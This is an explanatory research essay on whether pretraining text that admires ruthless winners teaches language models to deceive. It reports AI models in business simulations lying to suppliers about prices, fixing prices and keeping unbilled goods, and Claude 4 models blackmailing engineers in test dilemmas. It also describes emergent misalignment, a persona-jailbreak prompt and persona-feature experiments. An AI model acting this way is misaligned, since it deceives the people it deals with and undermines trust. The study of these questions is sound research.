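# Do pretraining corpora teach language models to admire ruthless winners?

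## The question, and how language models are trained

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 had $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. On day 200 of one run, the model emailed a new supplier and falsely told it that the previous distributor had charged about a fifth less for each item than the model had really paid.

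A language model is a program that learns to continue text, mostly from what people have written. Tycoons' memoirs, gangster scripts, sales manuals and forum boasts include people who got to the top by lying or bullying, and some of these texts present them as admirable. Opus 5.5 may have learned this admiration along with the tactics. But it had also gone through later training that favoured some answers over others, and its task in the test was to make money, so these texts are only one possible explanation for what it did.

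### What counts as ruthless

Ruthlessness here means seeking an advantage through deceit, coercion or breaking rules that others rely on. Wanting to win and driving a hard bargain don't count. A buyer who opens very low, plays two real quotes against each other and walks away from a supplier desperate for the sale is tough but honest. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated and real businesses, similarly treats asking for a low price as normal negotiation, but inventing a price history and using it as leverage as lying. Because models often misremember prices, the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

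The best-known borderline case is the bluff about a reserve price, which is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept. A buyer who would go to $9 and writes "$8 is my limit" has knowingly said something false, so on a literal reading this is deceit. But the statement concerns only the buyer's own intentions, and an experienced seller expects and discounts it. An invented quote is different because it is a claim about the market that the seller has reason to believe. It seems sensible to exclude reserve-price bluffs between experienced traders from the definition, but include them if the buyer has promised candour or the seller does not know the custom. An experimenter can also count the excluded bluffs separately, so that readers who disagree can add them back.

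Staying silent about someone else's mistake is harder to classify. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never billed. Such silence is sharp practice, whereas giving a false delivery count when the supplier asks is deceit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then dictate its prices. This plan is also hard to classify. Selling wholesale is ordinary trade and threatening to cut off supply is coercion, but planning to gain the power to make that threat falls somewhere between. Bluffing in poker, or in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, is easier to classify. It wrongs nobody, because the players have agreed to rules that allow deceit.

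### From a corpus to an assistant

A model's corpus is the collection of text that developers train it on. Developers usually measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model whose makers publish their training data, reports training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the first and largest stage.

During pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. For example, given the words "The dealer swore the horse was sound, though he knew it was", a model that has learned something about dealers, horses and lies will give "lame" a high probability. The procedure doesn't label the dealer as good or bad, but if the story goes on to praise him, the model learns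 to predict that praise too, which is how it could learn to admire people like him.

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has had no assistant training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story. In it, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he is after the same job. In the base model's continuation, David put his own ambitions first and wrote a lukewarm reference that left Linda with a slim chance. To continue the story, the model had to represent what each character wanted and believed. Marks and colleagues call such a character, with its typical aims and habits, a persona. David is one, and so is the helpful assistant in a chat window. On their account, later training mostly refines the assistant persona from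 material supplied by pretraining.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mix of documents. For *Olmo 3*, this stage used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the pretraining total, chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. A developer who filled this stage with business case studies would give the heroes of those studies far more weight than they had when the same pages were scattered through a web-sized corpus.

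Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model trains partly on example conversations to imitate, such as a request for an email to a supplier followed by a reply that cites only real quotes. It also trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 such pairs. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for all earlier training. Developers sometimes publish what they hope this stage will achieve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, says the company wants Claude to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". It adds that the model's behaviour might not always live up to this, and the invented price history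 is an example of such a failure.

Reward training, or reinforcement learning, is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Suppose a developer has a model run a simulated shop and scores it on its closing balance. If lying to a supplier lowers costs and nothing in the simulation penalizes it, lying becomes more likely, even if the corpus contained no praise for liars. If the scoring rule also deducts points for false quotes in the model's emails, the same exercise teaches the model to be honest.

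How much a training stage changes a model's values depends on the data and rewards it uses. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training, using 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. The model's ranking of values shifted most when it trained on example assistant conversations and on preference pairs. It shifted least during reward training, possibly because that stage consisted only of tasks with verifiable answers. Rewarding a model for the profit it makes running a shop could shift its values much more, so the Olmo result is weak evidence about that kind of training.

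In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated a similar, earlier problem, the tendency of Claude 4 models to blackmail engineers in fictional dilemmas. They considered three explanations: training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally encouraged blackmail, the habit had spilled over from training in other skills, or safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on its pretraining prior. The pretraining prior is what a model expects a character to do before post-training has taught it otherwise. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible, and think the model most likely took its expectations about AI characters from science fiction. All three explanations could also apply to the vending machine. Only the third gives the pretraining corpus a main role, and even then the relevant text might be about AI systems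 rather than human tycoons.

### Four claims inside one question

"The model admires ruthless winners" can mean at least four things: it has learned about ruthless tactics, it predicts that competitors will use them, it approves of people who win by using them, or it uses them itself. To see the difference, suppose a café is buying coffee beans. Its best offer so far is $9 a kilo, but the buyer could lie to a new roaster and say that someone else has offered $7.

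The weakest claim is that a model knows the tactic, meaning it can explain why an invented offer might bring the price down or can spot the trick in a transcript. Direct questions are enough to establish this, and any capable model will probably pass. This knowledge isn't worrying by itself, since a model needs it to help the roaster detect false quotes. A model with this knowledge can still predict that an ordinary café owner in a story will give the true figure.

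The model expects ruthlessness if, when it continues the café story, the buyer usually claims to have the $7 offer. Tice and colleagues define a similar concept, the alignment prior, as the distribution over good and bad behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona. Measuring the model's expectation takes many matched scenarios and a base model, because post-training changes the answers. It also takes a comparison with real buyers. If a third of them bluff and the model predicts a third, it has learned how often buyers bluff. Only an excess over the real rate would suggest that the corpus has given the model an exaggerated picture of how competitors behave. A model can also predict ruthless behaviour without praising it. The base model that had David undercut Linda was writing plausible fiction, and nothing in the passage presents him as admirable.

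A model approves of the lie if it rates a buyer who lied to get beans at $7 above one who got the same price honestly, or if it excuses the lie because it worked. The price has to be the same in both stories because the model may otherwise just be favoring the better deal. A second pair of stories, in which the same lie succeeds once and fails once, shows whether the model judges the lie less harshly when it works. The form of the question also matters, because an assistant trained to condemn lying will condemn it when asked directly but may still rank the liar first among candidates for a purchasing job.

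It is easy to read too much into signs that a model approves of ruthless behavior. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15 and then sold its own at $2.14. Claude Opus 5, whose water sales fell to zero overnight, accused Sol of manipulation but wrote in an email to a rival that it would not report the matter to head office, because Sol's conduct was competitive and not fraudulent. Claude tolerated the conduct, which falls short of admiring it, and its forgiving tone may have been a tactic.

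The claim about use concerns the model's own conduct. A model can approve of a tactic without using it. It might describe the lying buyer as a brilliant negotiator but still truthfully write "$9" when it buys the beans itself, because post-training taught it to be truthful in its own dealings. To test for use, an experimenter gives the model the buying task, shows it the real offer, and counts false quotes over many runs. A second version, in which the roaster's price is fixed and a lie gains nothing, helps to distinguish strategic lies from careless errors.

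A model can also use a tactic without approving of it. For example, a model that reward training has pushed towards false quotes may still call them wrong when asked. Similarly, a model may refuse a tactic because it disapproves or because it has calculated the risk of getting caught. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion with its rivals about thirty times while it continued lying to suppliers. We can't tell from the number of refusals alone which reason was behind them.

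### The causal claim

A model could know, expect, approve of and use ruthless tactics without the corpus being the cause. Ruthless-winner text is text in which someone succeeds by deceit, coercion or rule-breaking and is presented with approval. The title question adds the causal claim that the model would behave differently if this text were missing from the corpus and everything else stayed the same. Testing that claim requires at least two models with the same design and post-training, one of them trained without the text.

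Tice and colleagues built pairs of this kind for a different sort of text, discussion of AI systems. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged text with repeated documents from the remaining data, so that both corpora came to 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, any difference between the two models might have come from one being trained on less data. The match is still imperfect, because the filtered model was trained on fewer distinct documents.

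The matching would be harder for human winners. A filter that removes admiring biographies of crooked financiers also removes a lot of information about finance, so a model that quotes fewer false prices afterwards may only have become worse at negotiating. One remedy is to train another model for comparison, with an equal amount of ordinary business writing removed from its data. Another is to keep every story and rewrite only the narrator's judgment, so that the financier tells the same lies and makes the same fortune but the narrator no longer approves. This second remedy comes closest to testing the title question because it separates the effect of the admiration from the effect of the deeds.

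Such experiments require a lot of computing. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Synthetic document fine-tuning requires less. Researchers take an existing base model and train it further on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. If a model lies more after training on many extra stories about triumphant liars, then such stories can produce lying. The stories already in an ordinary corpus may not have that effect, which depends on how many there are and how much of their influence survives post-training.

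## How stories about winners could shape what a model does

A story about a lying financier can affect an email to a drinks supplier only if the model represents something the two have in common. The usual proposal is that they share a persona, such as the self-serving David in the base model's story about Linda. The model infers the persona partly from the situation. Two firms bidding for one contract on the last day before a deadline suggest different characters than neighbors competing at a village flower show do. If bidders in the corpus often lie, the model will predict that the next bidder lies too.

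Post-training doesn't remove this step. A chat model still replies by continuing a text, which is now a dialogue with the assistant as one of the speakers. A prompt that puts the assistant in charge of a struggling shop, lists its rivals and ranks it by its bank balance resembles the opening of a business thriller more than an ordinary chat. On this account, the resemblance makes the assistant more likely to act like the usual characters in business thrillers.

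### The mixture formula

The argument fits into one line of probability:

P(action | setting) = Σ P(persona | setting) × P(action | persona)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the personas the model can write. P(persona | setting) is the weight the model gives a persona in that setting. P(action | persona) is how often that persona takes the action.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ruthless persona lies to suppliers 60% of the time and every other persona does so 2% of the time. In a neutral setting the ruthless persona has a weight of 5%, so the model lies with probability 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049, or about 5% of the time. If a competitive setting raises that weight to 40%, the probability becomes 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.252, or about 25%. The model lies about five times as often because the weights changed, even though each persona lies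 at the same rate as before.

The corpus can affect both factors, because it teaches the model how ruthless people behave and where to expect them. By Bayes' rule, a jump from 5% to 40% requires the competitive details to be about thirteen times as common in text about ruthless characters as in text about everyone else. If the corpus also contains plenty of honest shopkeepers with rivals, deadlines and thin margins, both the ratio and the jump are smaller. To estimate the effect, researchers would therefore need to count honest competitors as well as ruthless characters.

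The formula makes an important simplification by letting the setting influence the choice of persona but not what that persona does. *R²A* (2026), which concerns methods for giving models a chosen persona, uses a more general version in which the setting affects both. This is more realistic, since an honest person under pressure may also lie. If the weights in the example stayed at 5% and 95% but the ordinary personas' rate of lying rose from 2% to 23%, the model would again lie about 25% of the time. An experimenter who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether competition made the model adopt a different persona or made its usual personas lie more often.

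The pattern of lies within a run is more informative. Suppose the model keeps one persona for the whole run. In the invented competitive setting, if the first email contains a lie, the model is 95% likely to have the ruthless persona, and the next email contains a lie 57% of the time. After an honest first email, the rate is 14%. With a single persona that lied at random in a quarter of its emails, the rate would be 25% in both cases. Clustered lies aren't conclusive, because a model that has invented a quote may repeat it to stay consistent with its earlier email. The evidence would be stronger if the lies came with other habits of the ruthless persona, such as cheating a customer who has nothing to do with the supplier.

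### Stories in which the ruthless lose

Much fiction punishes ruthless people. The swindler goes to prison, the tycoon dies alone, or the honest rival gets the contract. So training a model on more stories about ruthless competitors might not make it more ruthless.

Stories that punish a ruthless character, however, usually do so near the end. If a swindler lies for three hundred pages and is arrested on the last, a model trained to predict the next token still learns from three hundred pages of how he negotiates. When the model later writes to a supplier, its situation resembles the middle of the story, where the swindler is still lying. Even a cautionary tale could therefore strengthen the model's association between competition and deceit.

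How a story ends matters more when the prompt mentions success. If a developer tells the model that it is a highly successful trader, the model should favour the kinds of trader who succeed in its corpus. That prompt could push the model towards lying if ruthless-winner stories are more common, or towards keeping its word if cautionary tales are. Both arguments are inferences from the formula, and the persona experiments described below did not vary how stories end.

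Marks and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model predicts a plot as well as a character. They mention the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose hero starts out sympathetic and becomes corrupt. A model could portray a decent assistant for months of a simulated year and then have it become corrupt because that is how such stories go. Nothing in the assistant's character at the start would predict the change.

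### What insecure code implies about its author

Some of the best evidence that models infer a character from conduct comes from experiments that contain no stories. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. This spread from one narrow fault to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

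Their control experiment matters most for stories. They trained another model on nearly the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and most of the broad misconduct disappeared. Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of person would give each answer. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is probably careless, malicious or both, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class is a teacher. In terms of the formula, the first dataset raises the weight of malicious personas everywhere, while the second gives no evidence for raising it.

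They make the same point with a comparison to children. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. A novel about a crooked tycoon is closer to the school play, because it depicts a third person and so gives the model little evidence about the assistant. This is a serious objection to the idea that stories about liars make an assistant lie, since a model has to be able to depict liars without becoming one. The objection weakens if a prompt gives the assistant the tycoon's job.

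The effect of apparent purpose also seems to depend on the model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A small difference in the expected direction appeared in the first step of training, but not in the answers.

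### Features that respond to villains

If fine-tuning brings out a character that the model already knows, researchers should be able to find that character inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first widened the experiment by writing good and bad advice on health, law, careers, personal finance, car repair and other subjects, with 6,000 requests for each. Training on the bad advice again caused broad misconduct. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

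They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from the base model behind GPT-4o. They picked out the 1,000 features that had become much more active after the bad training, turned up each one in the original model, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that caused the most misconduct. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

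The web texts that activated this feature most strongly were mainly quotations from morally dubious people. They included German airmen joking about shooting up mansions, a newspaper report on prizes for sexist remarks, and a mock history that congratulates Texas on prospering from oil and the forced labour of German prisoners. The Texas piece comes closest to ruthless-winner text because it praises profitable coercion, but the praise is ironic. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm too. A program that counted approving words would probably misclassify such passages.

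One of the top examples from chat logs is closer to the title question. This prompt tells the model to play a career counsellor who pursues personal success and money regardless of the harm to others, using deception or crime if necessary. But the prompt is also a jailbreak, an attempt to get round a model's safety training, and the feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that ask for a persona. It could be responding to the ambition or to the order to drop all ethics. Wang and colleagues took their web examples from a public collection rather than GPT-4o's training data, so those examples show what the feature responds to but not which documents the model learned it from.

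Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most powerful feature was one they call "Machiavellian Strategist". It responds to statements that a goal justifies harsh, unethical or illegal methods, which is much the same excuse a ruthless winner would give. Turning it up raised the share of misaligned answers from almost none to about 16%. Turning it down cut misaligned answers from 25% to 4% in a model trained on bad medical advice, but only from 21% to 18% in one trained on bad legal advice. The answers were replies to eight open-ended chat questions, so we can't tell from them whether the feature becomes active when Qwen has to outbid a rival.

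### From reading about villains to acting like one

Vetter and colleagues then investigated what kinds of document activate such features by running a million web pages from Olmo 3's published corpus through the models and ranking the pages. The top pages often concerned villains, domination and coercive control, and many were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. A high rank doesn't prove that a page, or others like it, created the feature during pretraining.

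To test whether such pages could change behaviour, the researchers chose one feature in each of three models and fine-tuned the models on the matching pages. None of these features was the Machiavellian one. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same dataset size and learning rate.

| Text used for fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages about villains and the like, tidied and paired with a question | 4.6% | 32.1% |
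| New questions and answers that a model wrote from such pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written pages mostly made the model incoherent. The machine-written answers made it misaligned, more so when they were based on pages about villains than on random pages. So the content matters, but it had a clear effect only after a model had rewritten it as an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine's phrasing was responsible. They suggest that this kind of fine-tuning ties a character from pretraining to the assistant's role.

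Wang and colleagues had seen something similar with wrong answers and insecure code written by people. This data hardly activated the toxic persona feature, and after the researchers excluded models that rambled, less than 1% of the remaining models' answers were misaligned.

These results count against the simplest version of the claim, that reading about villains is enough. They are weaker evidence against the idea that pretraining supplies a character that later training or a prompt can bring out. A thousand pages shown to a finished assistant are also a poor substitute for millions of pages scattered through pretraining. Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing power to add or remove such pages during pretraining.

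### When the characters form

A simpler method than the sparse autoencoder starts from a chosen trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, had a model answer the same questions in an evil manner and in a harmless one. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted the harmless average from the evil one. The difference is a persona vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with the trait. Adding the vector while the model is writing strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

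An "evil" vector is a poor measure of ruthlessness. According to Marks and colleagues, it breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, among others. A buyer who lies to get a lower price on coffee beans is being manipulative, but has no use for conspiracy theories and isn't trying to make the roaster suffer. A vector for ruthless competition would need a closer contrast, such as between a buyer who invents a rival offer and one who bargains just as hard with a real one.

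In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used saved copies of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to find out when such directions appear. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the story after Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They could extract a working evil vector after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens. Vectors from these early copies still steered the finished assistant, although the directions changed considerably as pretraining went on. Training on preferred and rejected answers weakened the evil vector's effect but did not remove it.

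If models learn about ruthless competitors on the same course, removing stories about them only from the midtraining mix would come far too late to stop a model from learning the character. It could still lead the model to give the character less weight in a business setting. The Olmo results don't show whether it would, because the study covered only four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) and did not compare competitive prompts with neutral ones.

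### How much the persona selection model explains

Marks and colleagues describe a persona selection model, in which post-training selects the assistant from the characters learned in pretraining. If this model is right, the assistant's traits explain most of what a user sees. As *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out, it should then be possible to understand much of an assistant's behaviour by questioning its base model.

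Some evidence supports this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a pretrained model's internal activity on test questions could predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that the emotion in a passage is as easy to detect in the activity of base models as in that of their post-trained versions. Nadaf tested cause and effect by giving Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one, and extracting the directions in its activity that separated the two. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the task it was being fine-tuned on. And because he extracted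 the directions from a post-trained model, we can't tell whether they came from pretraining.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and one case they discuss is commercial. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, fixed prices with other sellers and lied to reduce its costs. The assistant's character may have caused this behaviour. But programs have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level from reward alone, without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character. The mixture formula has no term for lies that a model has learned purely from reward.

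They also describe a halfway case in which training teaches the model to switch to whichever persona earns the most reward. In a business simulation, the model might use a charming persona with customers and a ruthless one with suppliers, even if neither persona cares about profit. The model would have learned the ruthless persona in pretraining and learned when to use it from the reward.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models from four families play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire on morality, repeating each question ten times. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either extreme of the scale was 19% before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. The characters became cruder and contradicted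 themselves more often. A model in this state might confuse a tough but honest buyer with a crooked one. An increase in lying would then reflect a loss of distinctions between characters, and not only a stronger tendency to play the ruthless one.

Another difficulty is that a model can behave badly and still describe itself as well behaved. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad advice or code. They then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a harmful one and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on risky financial, medical or sporting advice chose the harmful AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the well-behaved one, but they also gave harmful answers to 65% to 97% of questions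 when the researchers counted the worst of ten attempts at each. A model that lies to suppliers could likewise describe itself as an honest trader, so researchers would need to measure how often it lies rather than rely on what it says about its values.

Tests on base models can mislead in a similar way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added text about a desirable assistant persona from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. If ruthless-winner text works the same way, base models trained with and without it could look almost identical until developers turned them into assistants.

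## Measuring how a corpus portrays ruthless success

On the mixture account, how strongly a business setting brings out a ruthless persona depends on how often competitors in the corpus cheat and how often they play fair. No published study appears to have counted either, or to have recorded whether training text portrays people who win by cheating favourably. Such a count is possible because some developers publish their corpora, and researchers have already labelled samples of them for narrative style and political opinion.

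### Labelling conduct, outcome and stance

Each document needs three labels: conduct (ruthless or fair), outcome (win or loss) and the narrator's stance (approving, neutral or condemning). Only one of the twelve possible combinations, a ruthless win that the narrator approves of, counts as ruthless-winner text. The examples in the table are invented.

| Conduct and outcome | Narrator approves | Narrator is neutral | Narrator condemns |
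|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthless, wins | Memoir that celebrates ruining a rival with false rumours (ruthless-winner text) | News report of a takeover won by threats | Exposé of a swindler who kept the money |
| Ruthless, loses | Ballad about a charming bank robber who is shot | Summary of a fraud conviction | Cautionary tale |
| Fair, wins | Profile of an honest founder | Trade-press notice of a new contract | Satire on a dull man who got rich by working hard |
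| Fair, loses | Tribute to a grocer who refused to cheat | Bankruptcy notice | Column mocking a seller who was too honest to survive |

Most documents, such as recipes and software manuals, have no competitors in them and get no labels. For the rest, comparing cells matters more than any single total. The column that mocks an honest seller contains no ruthless winner but might have a similar effect, which is another reason to count every cell.

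The stance label describes the narrator's attitude rather than the characters', because a novelist can let a gangster boast for a whole chapter without admiring him. Irony, as in the mock history of Texas, is harder to label. The outcome label depends on how much of the document the labeller reads, because a swindler may be rich in chapter three and in prison by the end. A model also learns from chapter three, so it makes sense to record who is ahead in each part of a long text as well as who finally wins.

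The winner's occupation may be worth recording as a fourth label. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tuned models on 6,000 stories about people, the assistant selectively adopted the behaviour of characters who resembled it. If pretraining works the same way, a story about a dishonest adviser or purchasing clerk would influence the assistant more than one about a dishonest warlord.

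### Counts of other things

*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to counting portrayals. It scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from Dolma, an open corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features of storytelling. These include how central conflict is to the passage and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, scored high on both, while Wikipedia scored low. Text about crime and law had plenty of conflict but gave little of the characters' perspective.

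Conflict is a poor substitute for ruthlessness because its definition also covers a sailor's fight with a storm or a student's struggle with self-doubt. A three-sentence passage will also rarely show who wins. Because Johnson and colleagues oversampled narrative passages, their figures don't show what share of the whole corpus any kind of story makes up.

In *Social Story Frames*, Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) offer a better starting point for the stance label. They trained a model to predict how readers would respond to 6,140 Reddit stories, including whether they would judge a character positively, neutrally or negatively and what moral they would draw. In surveys, people rated at least 94% of the predictions as plausible. But these labels describe readers' reactions, and readers may despise a hero whom the storyteller admires.

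*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) is the best template for the whole procedure. It drew random samples from open corpora and used language models to label each document's political leaning. Of 473,837 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, 3.84% leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. A sample of this size would also suit a search for ruthless winners. If they appear in one document in 400, it would contain about 1,200 such documents, whereas a sample of 10,000 would contain about 25.

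Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers. They scored each issue as (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support it and O the number that oppose it. For the Olmo 3 base model and its pretraining corpus, the correlation was 0.92. Researchers could do the same with eight ruthless tactics, such as inventing offers or fixing prices, to test whether the models' answers excuse the same tactics as the documents do.

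A high correlation would suggest, but not prove, that the corpus caused the model's attitude, as Ceron and colleagues say of their own result. They used only eight issues, and the positions in the four pretraining corpora they studied were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Their study is also a reason to label post-training data, because left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus but by 6.3 to 1 in its example conversations, even though politics was rarer there.

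### Where ruthless winners are likely to appear

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a system that sorts web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. The researchers had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels, and ran the classifiers on a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers agreed with it 93.5% of the time on topic and 91.8% on format.

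The table gives the categories most relevant to ruthless winners, as percentages of the corpus. It also shows how these percentages change under two quality filters, which developers use to select better pages. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value, and DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly conversations with GPT-4.

| Category | Cleaned web corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
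|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: Finance and business | 7.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Topic: Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Topic: Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Topic: Crime and law | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Topic: Games | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Format: Personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Format: News article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Format: Comment section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Format: Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
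| Format: Audio transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Format: Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Two developers who start from the same web pages can therefore train their models on quite different text. The DCLM-fasttext filter nearly triples the share of creative writing, while the FineWeb-Edu filter cuts it by about a third and removes most text about games. Both filters increase the share of nonfiction writing, which includes memoirs, profiles and obituaries.

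Business journalism falls mainly under the finance and business topic, but so do tax advice, insurance and marketing. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are almost independent, so multiplying their shares roughly estimates the overlap. News articles about business would make up about 0.7% of the corpus, and business profiles, memoirs and editorials about 0.5%, or 1 billion tokens. The profiles and memoirs are probably the richer source of ruthless-winner text, because news reports are less likely to praise anyone.

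WebOrganizer has no category for management and self-help books. Their advice also appears in blog posts, lists and tutorials, often without any story. A sentence such as "Tell the supplier you have a better offer, even if you don't" recommends deceit and implies that it will work, even without a character or an ending. Such advice should probably count as ruthless-winner text. It may affect a model more than a story does, since pages about villains had a clear effect on Gemma 3 only after a model had rewritten them as answers to questions.

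Strategy classics have no category either. Machiavelli's *The Prince* and Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* are short, but there is a vast amount of commentary on them, and deduplication, which removes repeated documents, won't catch a paraphrase. A labeller would also have to distinguish the books' original subject from the uses later writers make of it. Deceiving an enemy general in wartime is different from deceiving a supplier, so a business column that recommends Sun Tzu's methods for contract talks may be ruthless even if the passage it quotes is not.

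Creative writing is a small part of web text, though some developers add collections of books. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) studied what BERT, an early language model, learned from novels by comparing a version trained on novels and Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia alone. It looked for passages in the novels where the first version predicted missing words much better. Every passage in the sample had several characters talking, thinking about or touching one another. This fits the idea that fiction teaches models how people treat each other, but the comparison did not distinguish honest from dishonest characters.

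Game forums will probably produce many false alarms, because players boast about betrayals that the rules allow and others congratulate them. Short posts often leave out the context a labeller would need to distinguish these boasts from boasts about cheating another player out of real money.

Court records should mostly fall in other cells, because the narrator is a judge or a clerk and the person who cheated has often lost. WebOrganizer gives no separate figure for them. It groups transcripts of hearings with films, podcasts and interviews under audio transcripts. It puts financial crime under finance and business, so a fraud trial and a flattering profile of the same fraudster can have the same topic.

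The Pile, an open corpus, includes a collection of emails from staff at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. People often cite these emails as an example of bad training data. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) calls such data a direct pathway by which models may have learned deception, but it doesn't measure any effect. The emails also fit the scheme poorly because they have no narrator, much office email is routine, and people who wrote before the collapse couldn't describe how things ended.

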